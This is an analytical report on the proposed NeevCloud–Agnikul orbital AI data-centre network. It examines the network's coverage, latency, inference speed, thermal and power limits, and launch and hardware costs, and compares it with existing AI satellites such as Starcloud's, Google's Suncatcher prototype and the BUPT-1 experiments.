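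Here 6,371 km is the Earth's radius and 6,771 km is the radius of the orbit. An angle of 6.5 degrees spans 721 km along the ground. The signal path is 400 km when the satellite is directly overhead and 844 km at the edge of its range, so the round trip takes 2.7 to 5.6 ms. The satellite can serve 0.32 percent of the Earth's surface at a time, and it stays in the usable part of a user's sky for at most 3.3 minutes.

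| Altitude | Longest signal path | Round trip | Longest pass | Share of the Earth in range | Average nodes in range, with 600 in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 844 km | 2.7 to 5.6 ms | 3.3 min | 0.32% | 1.9 |
| 550 km | 1,123 km | 3.7 to 7.5 ms | 4.5 min | 0.54% | 3.3 |
| 1,200 km | 2,204 km | 8.0 to 14.7 ms | 9.3 min | 1.8% | 10.6 |

Guo and colleagues also give 4.5 minutes as the length of an overhead pass at 550 km. The two altitude ranges the companies have announced therefore imply quite different services. Coverage is easy to provide at 1,200 km, but for many users the signal's travel time alone exceeds the promised 10 ms. A 400 km orbit makes the travel time short enough but gives sparse coverage.

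A signal can therefore travel fast enough to meet NeevCloud's 10 ms target from orbit, but a data centre on the ground can meet it too. By Troch and colleagues' rule, fibre carries a signal 685 km and back in 10 ms, which gives a ground site nearly the same reach as an orbital node at an altitude of 400 km. Because ground sites stay in place, half a dozen could cover almost all of mainland India around the clock.

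### From one node to 600

A single node that can reach 0.32 percent of the Earth's surface at any moment serves an average location for 0.32 percent of the time, or 4.6 minutes a day, usually in two short passes. This is enough for the pilot, which only has to show that the equipment works.

The 30 to 40 nodes promised for the early network would not support a continuous service. If their ranges never overlapped, 40 nodes would cover an average location for about three hours a day, split into roughly 70 passes with an average wait of 18 minutes between them. A ship could use this service to send a batch of documents for translation, but the gaps would be too long for steering a drone.

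Six hundred nodes would put an average of 1.9 in range, but that doesn't guarantee everyone one at all times, because satellites can't hold an even pattern over a turning planet. Their orbits converge towards the poles and spread out at the equator. If 600 nodes were scattered at random, an average spot would have none in range for 15 percent of the time, or three and a half hours a day. Careful arrangement can close these gaps. In near-polar orbits at 400 km, the smallest regular pattern that does so takes about 610 nodes, for example 19 orbits with 32 nodes each.

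So "more than 600" is almost exactly the minimum for coverage without gaps. Each failed node would open a moving gap until its replacement arrived, and nodes that power down in eclipse would open more. NeevCloud could fill the gaps by flying at 550 km, or use fewer nodes by giving up the far north and south. But in Delhi it promised to cover 98 percent of the globe, according to News9Live, which means reaching latitudes of about 78 degrees, well beyond any customer in India.

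Agnikul's small rocket helps coverage because it can take each node directly to the orbit where it is needed. But with 50 launches a year, Agnikul could maintain only 150 to 250 nodes, which would give an average location at most 12 to 19 hours of service a day.

Guo and colleagues simulated 64 groups of computing satellites at 600 km. If the groups were spread evenly, they could cover an average spot for up to 40 percent of the day. But all of them were in dawn-dusk orbits, which left them unevenly spaced. Singapore could reach one directly for only 10.9 percent of the day, compared with 33.8 percent for Tromsø, in the far north of Norway.

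People are also unevenly spread. If 600 nodes were spaced evenly, most would be over oceans at any moment, and about four would be above India. The companies claim each node could handle 10 million calls a day, so those four could handle one call per Indian every five weeks. Nodes just across the border could help, but they would have their own users.

NeevCloud plans to send each request to the nearest node, which would make this worse. Guo and colleagues tested that rule with demand spread by world population and equal in total to the constellation's capacity. It served only 34.6 percent of requests, because the busiest group received nearly 14 times what it could process while others sat idle. Sending the excess to other groups within reach served every request, but over longer distances.

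### Getting a request to a node

A customer could have a terminal, a flat dish that tracks satellites by steering its radio beam electronically. Only this arrangement achieves the 3 to 6 ms in the table. The dish has to switch to another node every three minutes or less. Guo and colleagues allow 0.1 to 2 seconds to set up a radio link, and 2 seconds for a laser link between satellites. A terminal that can hold two links at once can connect to the next node before it drops the current one.

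NeevCloud's website describes another arrangement, in which ground stations connect the orbital network to its users. A request travels over the ordinary internet to a ground station and then up to the satellite, and the answer returns the same way. Computing in orbit can't give these users faster answers, because a computer at the ground station would respond sooner than one 400 km above it.

The request could also go up to one satellite and across to another by laser. This is necessary when the node overhead is busy or dark, or when no node is overhead, and it adds little delay unless the relay is long. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, allowing direct links as well as relays shortened the one-way signal delay by an average of only 1.26 ms in Tromsø and less than half a millisecond in Singapore, Shanghai and Beijing. For a computing cluster in a dawn-dusk orbit at 650 km, Troch and colleagues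 calculate a round trip of 5.4 ms for a user directly under the orbit, and about 80 ms for one 10,000 km to the side.

### The model is slower than the signal

A language model processes the question, then generates its answer one token at a time. An 8-billion-parameter model on a 25-watt chip can probably generate at most 25 tokens a second, or one every 40 ms. Even with no signal delay, such a node could not produce a word in 10 ms.

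Large models on data-centre GPUs can be faster, because those chips read memory far more quickly. Guo and colleagues simulated GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, on groups of four satellites with eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs each. When requests went to the least busy group, the typical time per token was 16 ms. Processing the question took roughly a tenth of a second.

The table below uses these speeds to estimate the wait for a 100-token answer. The estimate for the small chip includes an assumed 0.16 seconds to read a 100-token question. In the satellite relay case, the request travels through an internet satellite at 550 km to a ground station, then through 1,000 km of fibre to a data centre.

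| Where the model runs | Signal round trip | Wait for the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25-watt chip on a node in range | up to 6 ms | 4.2 s |
| 25-watt chip beside the user | none | 4.2 s |
| Data-centre GPUs, by satellite relay | up to 30 ms | 1.7 s |
| Data-centre GPUs, over a slow internet connection | 150 ms | 1.9 s |
| Data-centre GPUs, through a geostationary satellite | 520 ms | 2.2 s |

Geostationary satellites orbit at nearly 36,000 km, and Troch and colleagues put the round trip through one at about 520 ms. Even with that delay, the ground data centre would finish its answer in about half the time the orbital node needs, using a much more capable model. If NeevCloud flew data-centre GPUs instead, the node would finish only 24 ms sooner than the ground data centre reached by satellite relay.

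Simulated and measured results also suggest that distance matters less than how busy the computers are. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, sending requests to the nearest group gave the first word soonest, after a typical 120 ms. Sending them to the least busy group raised the average signal delay on the way up from 25 to 46 ms, but cut the typical wait for the complete answer from 5.4 to 3.8 seconds. On the ground, *WANSpec* (2026) timed Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in different regions of Amazon's cloud for three days and found that queues were sometimes so long that a data centre on another continent answered first. *PlanetServe* (2025) describes a system that passes requests through several regions to protect privacy. Routing messages around the world took about 0.9 seconds, which the paper treats as modest compared with the time a language model needs.

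Network delay matters more for short tasks. *Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* cites a 2022 estimate that network delay accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the total wait when inference runs in a central data centre. A model might need only a few milliseconds to spot a vehicle in a photograph, but the photograph has to reach the satellite first. At 50 megabits a second, the uplink speed in one of Guo and colleagues' simulations, a half-megabyte picture takes 80 ms to send, many times longer than the signal takes to travel to the satellite.

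AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, are the other exception. Troch and colleagues point out that an agent whose model is in orbit and whose tools are on Earth may need a separate round trip for each step. At 80 ms per round trip, fifty steps add 4 seconds. A shorter signal path reduces this delay, but so does keeping the model near its tools, nearly all of which are on the ground.

### Conversations that outlast a pass

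Many chatbot conversations last longer than three minutes, by which time the node that started the conversation is out of range. The key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text at each turn, stays on that node.

The user could stay connected to the original node through other satellites. After ten minutes the node is about 4,300 km away, and the round trip takes a little over 30 ms. From the far side of the Earth, it would take about 150 ms. These delays are fine for a chat but exceed the promised 10 ms. The connection would hold only if NeevCloud's laser links work and the node doesn't power down in eclipse.

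Moving the notes to a new node is harder because they can be very large. Troch and colleagues use a measured size of 3.15 gigabytes for a large model and 8,000 tokens of text. A laser link at 100 gigabits per second would carry that in a quarter of a second. A radio link to the ground at 100 megabits per second would take over four minutes, which is longer than the pass.

The new node can also start again by rereading the conversation's text, which is a tiny amount of data. Guo and colleagues compared this with staying on the same group of satellites. In conversations with at least 4,096 tokens of history, the first word typically arrived after 183 ms when the user stayed on one group, and after 462 ms when each turn went to whichever group was least busy. The delay would be longer on small chips. A chip that performs 10 trillion operations a second would need about 13 seconds to reread 8,000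 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. NeevCloud hasn't said which approach it would take.

### Relaying the request or computing on the spot

The most serious objection to NeevCloud's case for speed is that a satellite link solves the access problem whether or not the satellite carries AI chips. People in remote places need a satellite terminal to reach an orbital node, and with a terminal they can already reach a data centre on the ground. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* notes that Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites and provides broadband around the world. A satellite that only relays data gives users access to any model on the internet, including the strongest ones, and engineers can repair or replace the computers on the ground.

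India might not want its border posts to depend on a foreign network. It could use its own geostationary satellites, with a delay of half a second. That is tolerable for reports, translation or questions from a soldier in the field, but too slow for controlling a drone, for which there is a better option.

A device that can power a compact satellite terminal could carry the computer itself, because the terminal uses about as much electricity as one of the chips that fit NeevCloud's power budget. Robots and drones already use this kind of chip, and one beside the user gives the same answers with no signal delay, no gaps in coverage and no subscription. A border camera with its own chip can watch all night and send a short alert when it detects something, instead of streaming video to a node that may be in Earth's shadow.

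An orbital node has some advantages over a chip at the user's location. Hundreds of users can share its hardware, whereas each might otherwise need a chip that sits idle most of the day. It can also link several chips to run a larger model than a drone can carry, and NeevCloud can update its models centrally. A data centre on the ground has the same advantages, which concern cost and convenience more than speed. For the near future, *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends running urgent tasks and those that save bandwidth on the satellite, while keeping training, storage and backup on the ground.

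### Where a computer in orbit helps most

For data collected in orbit, the delay comes from waiting for a ground station and then sending large files. At 100 megabits a second, a 10-gigabyte set of images takes 13 minutes to download, or four full passes for a satellite at 400 km. A short list of findings could go through a relay in well under a second, so the fast disaster information Moin promised in the interview with Padmanabhan is a reasonable goal.

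It is less clear that this work needs ORIOn, because the simplest place for the computer is on the satellite that takes the pictures. The Indian imaging company Pixxel and the AI company Sarvam are planning a satellite called Pathfinder, on which Sarvam's models would analyse crops, infrastructure and weather patterns, according to Outlook Business. NeevCloud's nodes would have to carry their own cameras or receive data from other companies' satellites over compatible links, and the company has announced no partner for this.

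Ships also have good reason to use orbital data centres if their nearest relay satellites lack laser links. Without those links, a satellite must be in view of both the ship and a ground station at the same time, so at an altitude of 550 km it can only connect ships within about 1,900 km of a station. Farther out, an orbital node that already holds the model can still answer without a ground station. Ships that can use Starlink don't face this limit, because its satellites have laser links.

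The same independence could be valuable after an earthquake or cyclone, or if an enemy cut undersea cables or attacked data centres. A node could keep serving anyone with a working terminal, even if every ground station in the region were down. For border posts, this resilience and Indian control are much better reasons to use the network than a 10 ms difference in response time. But the resilience depends on having most of the constellation in place. With 40 nodes, rescuers would be out of range for 21 hours a day.

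### Who would pay for it

Neither company has named a customer who intends to use the finished service. In November, Business Standard described NeevCloud as Agnikul's first customer, referring to its purchase of the launch and platform. The companies list defence, shipping and healthcare among the uses, but they have announced no contract, trial or letter of intent from any organisation in those fields. Defence customers in particular might keep such agreements secret.

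Sen told Computer Weekly that orbital data centres could be worth $3 billion to $5 billion within two to three years, and $50 billion by 2040. These estimates cover the whole industry and aren't evidence that anyone will pay extra for a shorter signal delay. AI that runs inside India is clearly in demand, but that demand is now going to data centres on the ground. Business Standard expects financial technology companies to benefit from OpenAI's Indian servers because the Reserve Bank of India requires them to process and store data locally.

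Starcloud argues that energy for data centres is getting harder to find on Earth, and doesn't promote its satellites as faster. If it is right about energy, computers in orbit could be worthwhile even when their answers arrive slightly later. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, told McKinsey that people generally don't notice delays below about 200 ms, and that orbit suits nearly all inference except work that needs a response in under 50 ms. Troch and colleagues likewise consider a few hundred milliseconds acceptable for chat.

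## AI computers already in orbit

AI models already run on satellites, one of which carried an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for data centres on the ground. NeevCloud therefore doesn't have to prove that AI hardware can work in orbit. But the AI satellites with published power figures had about a kilowatt at most, a tenth or less of what NeevCloud plans, and the best-documented ones had to stop computing regularly to cool down.

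Small AI processors have flown in orbit for years. In 2020 the European Space Agency launched Φ-sat-1, which used AI to discard cloudy pictures of the Earth before sending down the rest. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has tested ordinary commercial servers on the International Space Station since 2017. Since 2025, companies have begun to fly larger chips and AI models that can hold a conversation.

### Starcloud's H100

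Starcloud launched its first satellite on 2 November 2025. It weighed about 60 kg, according to Nvidia, and was the size of a small refrigerator. One of its five GPUs was an H100, whose most powerful version can draw 700 watts. The satellite had only about 1 kilowatt available, so it probably couldn't have run all five GPUs at full speed at the same time.

About a month after launch, the H100 ran Gemma, a family of small Google models that anyone can download. In December it trained nanoGPT, a language model, on the works of Shakespeare, according to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), a Chinese news report. Training tests a chip more than answering one question does, because each step builds on the last and errors can accumulate, but nanoGPT is small enough to train on a laptop.

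Starcloud's satellite is good evidence that a data-centre chip can survive a launch and work in orbit. It does not show how long the chip could run at full power, which matters more for a company that wants to sell computing all day.

### Google's Suncatcher prototype

Google launched a satellite with four of its TPU chips on 1 October 2026. It built the satellite with Planet, an American company that photographs the Earth from orbit, as Beals announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). The team spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems before sending the first prompt.

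The satellite's copy of Gemma 4 wrote a haiku about being in space. Beals called the haiku the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* that the engineers then asked for limericks and reports on the satellite's own systems.

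The satellite can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, and only for 15 to 20 minutes. Stanciuc attributes this to the power supply, which produces at most 1 kilowatt. Around the time of the launch, Haslam (2026), in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, and NPR, in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), attributed the short runs to heat. Both explanations could be right, since the panels may produce too little power for a second chip and the radiators may be unable to cool even one for long.

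If the satellite can do one 20-minute run in each orbit of about 95 minutes, one chip works for a fifth of the time and the other three sit idle. The satellite would then do about 5 percent of the computing that the four chips could do on the ground. Google may be able to run them more often, and it never meant this satellite to be efficient. Beals told NPR that it was "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space.

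The result is still discouraging for NeevCloud's mass budget. Google's satellite has an easier orbit, almost never in the Earth's shadow, yet Beals said that the radiators were among the heaviest parts on board and that the team was looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips. A NeevCloud node would have to shed more than ten times as much heat, for nearly an hour at a time.

The haiku is also weak evidence of how quickly an orbital data centre could respond to NeevCloud's customers, who would expect an answer within seconds. Google sent the prompt as the satellite passed over a ground station, and the answer came down over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic.

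Google hopes to keep the satellite working for a year and is now testing how heat and radiation affect the chips. The results could be useful to NeevCloud because they would show whether chips in orbit make silent errors as often as Google's proton-beam tests suggested.

### China's Three-Body satellites

On 14 May 2025, a Long March 2D rocket launched the first 12 satellites of China's Three-Body Computing Constellation. Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, runs the project with the satellite company ADA Space. They eventually want about 2,800 satellites.

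Three-Body's developers said at launch that each satellite could perform up to 744 trillion operations a second and carried an AI model with 8 billion parameters, and that laser links would carry up to 100 gigabits a second between satellites. Three-Body is closer to ORIOn than Starcloud's satellite is, both in its use of many linked machines and in the size of its model, which is about the largest that one of NeevCloud's 25-watt chips could comfortably run.

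The satellites mainly process data collected in space, though, rather than answer questions from millions of people. The 744 trillion operations are a rated speed, and a satellite may be able to use its chips for only a small part of the time, as Google's prototype shows.

### Axiom Space's nodes

Axiom Space has put computers on the International Space Station and in separate orbits. Its first data-centre prototype, AxDCU-1, went to the station in autumn 2025 to test cloud software, machine learning and cybersecurity tools. Because the station provides power and cooling, and astronauts can attend to problems, AxDCU-1 tests software and electronics more than it tests whether a satellite can operate unattended.

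On 11 January 2026 Axiom Space launched two orbital data centre nodes alongside the first relay satellites of the Canadian company Kepler Communications. Axiom describes them as the first dedicated data centre nodes in low Earth orbit, but does not give their mass, power or chips, or any test results. It says their laser links run at 2.5 gigabytes a second, but probably means 2.5 gigabits, an eighth as much, because that is the speed in the American military standard the links follow.

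Under Axiom's plan, imaging satellites would send their raw pictures by laser to a nearby node for processing. The nodes use an existing standard for these links, so they are compatible with satellites Axiom didn't build. NeevCloud hasn't said what standard it will use.

### TakeMe2Space

TakeMe2Space, a Hyderabad company, launched a small AI unit on ISRO's POEM-4 platform in December 2024 and ran more than 20 experiments on it, according to Business Standard. The company's next spacecraft, MOI-1, was lost in January 2026 when its PSLV rocket failed to reach orbit.

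TakeMe2Space booked the replacement, MOI-1A, on SpaceX's Transporter-18, which also carried Google's prototype. A carrier spacecraft from the Italian company D-Orbit was to release MOI-1A by 8 October, and TakeMe2Space expected to finish the first checks by 16 October.

Transporter-18 launched on 1 October as planned, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). But the story covers only Google's satellite, and it remains unconfirmed whether MOI-1A was on board, left the carrier or has done any work. Another satellite, MOI-1B, was due to launch in 2026.

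TakeMe2Space plans a larger test in late 2028, with two 100 kg satellites flying on a Falcon 9. Each would have 1.5 kilowatts of power, ten Nvidia Thor GPUs and a camera that can make out details about a metre across. A laser link would let the two share data and computing work. Ronak Kumar Samantray, the founder and chief executive, told Business Standard that this was the smallest orbital data centre "that actually behaves like one". The company hopes to have six satellites within a few years.

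TakeMe2Space's design is a useful check on NeevCloud's figures because it comes from an Indian company that has already flown AI hardware. It allows 150 watts of generated power for each GPU, six times NeevCloud's 25 watts per chip. At 150 watts each, a 12.5-kilowatt node would carry about 83 chips instead of 500. Thor is much more powerful than any chip that runs on 25 watts, so 83 of them might match the computing power of 500 smaller ones, but NeevCloud's published chip count would then be wrong.

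TakeMe2Space has also chosen an easier business. Its satellites would analyse the pictures they take, so even two could offer a useful service. The company wouldn't need thousands of customers with satellite terminals or a constellation that covers every place at all times.

Pixxel and Sarvam have the same idea for Pathfinder, their planned satellite. It would compete with ORIOn for some customers, although it wouldn't provide a general computing service for people on the ground.

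### Who would be India's first?

NeevCloud and Agnikul have promoted their project as India's first AI data centre in space. A Business Standard headline used almost the same words for TakeMe2Space's 2028 mission, though the article more precisely calls it India's first *networked* orbital data centre.

If any AI computer in orbit counts as an orbital data centre, TakeMe2Space was first, in December 2024, more than a year before Agnikul and NeevCloud announced their plan. It was also the first to run AI on a reused Indian rocket stage.

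If a data centre needs about a kilowatt of power, the title is still unclaimed. Agnikul's next launch is due in the first half of 2027, well over a year before TakeMe2Space's pair. NeevCloud could win with a kilowatt-class pilot if it is on that flight and the rocket reaches orbit. NeevCloud would lose much of that lead if the launch failed, and Pathfinder could also reach orbit first.

Agnikul and NeevCloud can more credibly call their service all-Indian than TakeMe2Space can, because TakeMe2Space has turned to SpaceX for its launches. NeevCloud's computers would go up on a privately built Indian rocket and stay attached to it, though the chips would probably still be foreign.

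### How heat and power limit the work

Starcloud and Google have announced that models ran in orbit, but *AI Infrastructure in Space* reports much more detailed measurements from two small satellites operated by the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. BUPT-1 is about the size of a carry-on suitcase and orbits at around 490 km, near the top of the lower altitude range given for NeevCloud's nodes. The researchers fitted it with two Raspberry Pi computers and two Huawei Atlas 200 AI boards, all ordinary commercial hardware, and recorded temperatures and battery levels every few seconds for about four months. An Atlas board draws roughly 20 watts, similar to the chips that NeevCloud's power budget allows.

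The boards passed their heat to a shared aluminium surface, which radiated it into space and was not allowed to exceed 30 °C. The surface took about nine hours to reach that limit with one Atlas board at full load, and about 40 minutes with both boards running. The operating system stopped one task after about 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second board after 110 minutes.

Running two boards reduced the total work completed before stopping to about 160 board-minutes, compared with 540 for one board alone. A single board produced only slightly more heat than the surface could shed, so the temperature rose slowly, but nearly all of the second board's heat was surplus.

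NeevCloud's nodes would have large, purpose-built radiators and could probably run hotter than 30 °C, but their thermal margin would still be small. If no heat could escape, a 350 kg aluminium node producing 12.5 kilowatts would warm by about 1 °C every 25 seconds. If its radiator were somewhat too small, or pointed at the sunlit Earth for too long, the node would soon have to switch off some of its chips.

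The battery limited BUPT-1 as well. In normal use, its daily average depth of discharge, the share of the battery's charge that had been used, was about 16 percent. Several days of continuous computing raised it to about 35 percent, above the design limit of 30. The researchers estimate that raising the average from 25 to 30 percent shortens the battery's life by about a quarter.

This supports Agnikul's decision to have its nodes idle in the dark. If a node computed through every eclipse, limiting each discharge to 30 percent of the battery's capacity instead of 50 percent would raise the battery's weight from 94 kg to about 156 kg. It is best to compute in sunlight, using as much of the panels' output as possible without drawing on the battery. BUPT-1 fell slightly short of this, with about 6 percent of its solar energy going unused.

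The researchers noticed no errors from radiation, but overheating ended tasks twice. They conclude that heat and power matter more than radiation for satellites in low orbit. That seems right for a short pilot at NeevCloud's altitude, but results from a few small boards over a few months are weak evidence of how 500 chips would perform over several years. Silent errors are also easy to miss unless someone checks the answers.

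### Software that can survive a shutdown

The Beijing researchers also ran a model with 2 billion parameters that answers questions about pictures and video. It heated its board from 45 °C to the 55 °C shutdown temperature in 48 seconds. Answering a question about a video can take several minutes of continuous work, and ordinary software starts over after every shutdown, so it might never finish.

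To solve this, the researchers wrote a program called Rover that saves its progress in different ways as the model works:

1. While the model processes the pictures, Rover saves the intermediate results between the layers of the network.
2. While the model reads the question, Rover divides the work into blocks, each covering part of the text and some of the layers. It keeps track of which blocks are complete.
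3. While the model writes the answer, Rover saves the key-value cache for several tokens at once, because saving after every token would slow it down.

After a restart, Rover first loads the data that lets the chip resume soonest, then fetches the rest while the chip works. In orbit, it completed most of its requests, including one after two shutdowns, while the software used for comparison completed none. In experiments based on temperatures recorded in orbit, Rover was up to 3.2 times as fast as other methods of saving progress. It used 4 to 10 percent more energy in normal operation.

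NeevCloud wouldn't need this for short chatbot answers. If a node shut down halfway through a four-second reply, another node in range could start again and the user would hardly notice. But restarting a long video analysis or an AI agent could lose many minutes of work, and a node that powers down in eclipse would interrupt these jobs about 15 times a day. NeevCloud would know exactly when each eclipse was due, so its software could save everything just before sunset.

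Getting new software into orbit can be slow too. The second satellite, BUPT-2, is in contact with the ground four to six times a day, for ten minutes at a time, and its uplink carries at most a few hundred kilobits a second. At 200 kilobits a second, a complete image-recognition program takes 10.7 hours to send, or about two weeks of contacts. The researchers' update system, SateLight, sends only the parts that have changed, which cut transmission time by 57 percent on average and 91 percent in the best case. If an update fails, the satellite goes back to the old version in about 36 seconds.

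NeevCloud's models would be much bigger than these programs. Even a 4-gigabyte model would take six to ten weeks to send over BUPT-2's link. At 100 megabits a second, it would take a little over five minutes, or two passes at 400 km. NeevCloud would have to repeat this for each of 600 nodes, unless the satellites could pass the model along by laser. SateLight's method may not help much, because a new model can differ from the old one in nearly every number.

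### What other companies plan next

In November 2025, Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027, according to its *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025). It has since launched one early, and plans to launch two more in 2027 that will generate more power and test a laser link. Google has also booked a flight for Suncatcher satellites on Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket, according to Jewett's *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (2026). Google eventually wants clusters of satellites, with dozens of TPUs on each satellite.

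SpaceX has much larger ambitions for Starmind, its planned AI satellites. It expects to begin deploying "orbital AI compute satellites" as early as 2028, according to a company filing reported by NPR. Nvidia has announced a 72-processor system for space, due in 2027. On the ground, one of Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks draws around 120 kilowatts, as much as ten NeevCloud nodes.

These are all still plans, and the dates could slip, as Agnikul's have. But Google and SpaceX can fund repeated tests with revenue from their other businesses, and SpaceX has its own rockets. If they roughly keep to these schedules, NeevCloud will have competitors in orbit long before its own network is complete.

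### From one kilowatt to ten

| | Mass | Power | AI processors | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's first satellite, launched 2025 | about 60 kg | about 1 kW | 5 | 60 kg |
| Google's prototype, launched 2026 | not known | up to 1 kW | 4, one at a time | not known |
| TakeMe2Space's satellites, planned for 2028 | 100 kg | 1.5 kW | 10 | 67 kg |
| NeevCloud's node, planned | 300 to 350 kg | 10 to 15 kW | about 500 | 20 to 35 kg |

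NeevCloud wants its satellites to have at least ten times the power of those that have flown, and at most about half the mass per kilowatt. Larger satellites usually have less mass per kilowatt, because a radio or a flight computer weighs much the same whatever the size of the solar panels. But at the mass per kilowatt of Starcloud's and TakeMe2Space's satellites, a 12.5-kilowatt node would weigh 750 to 830 kg, far more than Agnibaan can carry.

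These missions make it very likely that NeevCloud could run an AI model that answers questions from orbit. They are much weaker evidence that it could keep 500 chips working together on 10 kilowatts or more, because heat was already a problem with two small boards on BUPT-1 and a single TPU on Google's prototype.

They also leave Agnikul's part of the design almost untested, because Starcloud and Google used ordinary satellites and POEM-4 had little power.

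Google's engineers chose a few prompts and sent them when the satellite was ready. Serving customers would be another large step, because NeevCloud's customers could send requests at any time, including when a node was hot, in darkness or out of range.

NeevCloud would learn most from its pilot by running the chips at full power through the sunlit part of every orbit for several weeks, to see whether the temperature levels off.

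## What the network would cost

NeevCloud's figure of about $1 million for its first satellite probably covers the hardware but not the launch. If each node needs its own rocket, and launch prices are typical of other small rockets, the first 600 nodes would cost about $2.7 billion to $5.4 billion. Replacing old nodes would then cost at least $540 million a year. Neither company has announced funding close to that. Computing in orbit would also cost far more than on the ground, so NeevCloud would need customers willing to pay extra for coverage or for Indian control.

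### What $1 million covers

Vishwakarma puts the cost of the first satellite at ₹8 crore to ₹10 crore, or about $1 million, without saying whether that includes the launch. Sen told NDTV that the hardware alone would cost several crore rupees, mostly for the AI chips.

The two figures are consistent if the $1 million is for hardware. Nvidia's 16-gigabyte Orin module, which suits the node's power budget, has sold for around $600 to $700 in bulk, so 500 would cost $300,000 to $350,000. That is about ₹3 crore at ₹95 to the dollar, the rate implied by VCCircle's *Peak XV-backed RapidCanvas raises Series B funding led by Vertex Ventures* (2026). The remaining $650,000 or so would have to cover storage, solar panels, radiators, batteries, thrusters and a radio. That is a tight budget for space hardware and leaves no money for a rocket.

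Leaving the launch out of the pilot's cost is reasonable. Agnikul has to fly Mission-02 anyway to test its rocket, and launch companies often charge little to carry cargo on a first flight because the rocket may well fail. NeevCloud can't expect the same terms for the other 600 data centres.

### A rocket for every node

Neither company has announced a price for an Agnibaan launch, but the prices of other rockets give a rough idea. ISRO has put the cost of its small launcher, SSLV, at ₹30 crore to ₹35 crore. Rocket Lab charges about $8 million for an Electron, which can lift 300 kg, slightly less than the 350 kg mass of a node. SpaceX lists a whole Falcon 9 at $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, according to Turyshev, and sells space on shared flights for about $7,000 per kilogram.

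| Launch option | Cost per 350 kg node | Cost for 600 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Own rocket, at SSLV's price | $3.5 million | $2.1 billion |
| Own rocket, at Electron's price | $8 million | $4.8 billion |
| Shared Falcon 9 flight | $2.5 million | $1.5 billion |
| Full Falcon 9, by weight | $1.2 million | $0.7 billion |

The Falcon 9 options would also require an ordinary satellite body for each node. Adding the two small-rocket prices to NeevCloud's $1 million gives the cost of the plan as announced:

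| | Hardware only | With a $3.5 million launch | With an $8 million launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node | $1 million | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| Each of its 500 chips | $2,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| First 600 nodes | $0.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Replacing 120 to 200 nodes a year | $120 to $200 million | $540 to $900 million | $1.1 to $1.8 billion |

These totals leave out failed launches, insurance, staff and ground stations. Turyshev budgets $5 million to $50 million for each laser ground station, plus 5 to 15 percent of that each year to run it. Radio stations are usually cheaper. However, hardware should get cheaper when the companies make hundreds of nodes instead of one.

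### The money in view

NeevCloud's hardware for 600 nodes would alone cost more than Agnikul's valuation of about $500 million. Agnikul plans to spend the $17 million from its latest funding round on making rocket parts, recovering the first stage and developing a 350-acre campus in Tamil Nadu, according to Outlook Business' *Space Startup Agnikul Raises ₹150 Crore To Fund Reusable Rockets*. The government has since agreed to provide ₹200 crore ($21 million) for the reusable Agnibaan rocket, IANS reported.

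Agnikul has also committed to the Tirupati factory, which needs an initial ₹510 crore ($54 million), according to Business Standard. That is more than the funding round and the government support combined. Agnikul and Skyroot are among the space companies planning to invest ₹650 crore in Tamil Nadu, according to Business Standard's *Tamil Nadu Investment Conclave* (2026).

NeevCloud told Vishwakarma that it would pay for the first satellite itself. It wasn't raising money at the time but expected to need more as the network grew. Inc42 put NeevCloud's annual revenue at under $1 million, which is less than the satellite would cost. Its privately held parent, RackBank, doesn't publish quarterly results but clearly has access to more money. The ₹1,000 crore ($105 million) initially invested in RackBank's Raipur site would pay for 12 to 23 nodes, including their launches.

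Agnikul might keep the converted stages and rent them to NeevCloud. It wants its own "fleet of assets in orbit", according to Rediff. Renting would let NeevCloud spread its payments over several years, but Agnikul would have to pay for the rockets up front.

Investors have paid for satellite networks of this size before. OneWeb had raised about $3.4 billion for some 650 internet satellites when it went bankrupt in 2020, with 74 in orbit. The British government and India's Bharti group bought the company, which later finished the network. NeevCloud could conceivably raise a similar sum, but investors would probably want to see a working node and regular launches first.

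### What the cost studies found

Turyshev's method is the easiest to apply to NeevCloud. It leaves out the chips, on the assumption that they cost about the same anywhere, and compares the rest of the satellite with the buildings, power supply and cooling that it replaces. An orbital data centre can compete if:

(launch cost per kg + building cost per kg) × kg per kW + communications + operations ≤ ground cost per kW

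This infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt on the ground in the United States. To match that, a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. Launch alone costs $3,360 per kilogram on a full Falcon 9.

Launching a 12.5-kilowatt NeevCloud node would cost at least $3.5 million, but the node would replace ground infrastructure worth only $125,000 to $500,000. The gap is probably wider in India, where data centres are cheaper to build. At roughly $7,000 per kilowatt, a typical figure for Mumbai, the node would replace less than $90,000 worth of infrastructure.

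Satellite failures and ageing chips widen the cost gap between orbital and ground computing. Turyshev calculates that a 10 percent annual risk of losing a satellite raises the cost of the computing it delivers over five years by 27 percent. If chips on the ground also improve by about 20 percent a year, the increase is 93 percent. NeevCloud would have to launch another rocket to install newer chips, while a ground operator could install them in an existing building.

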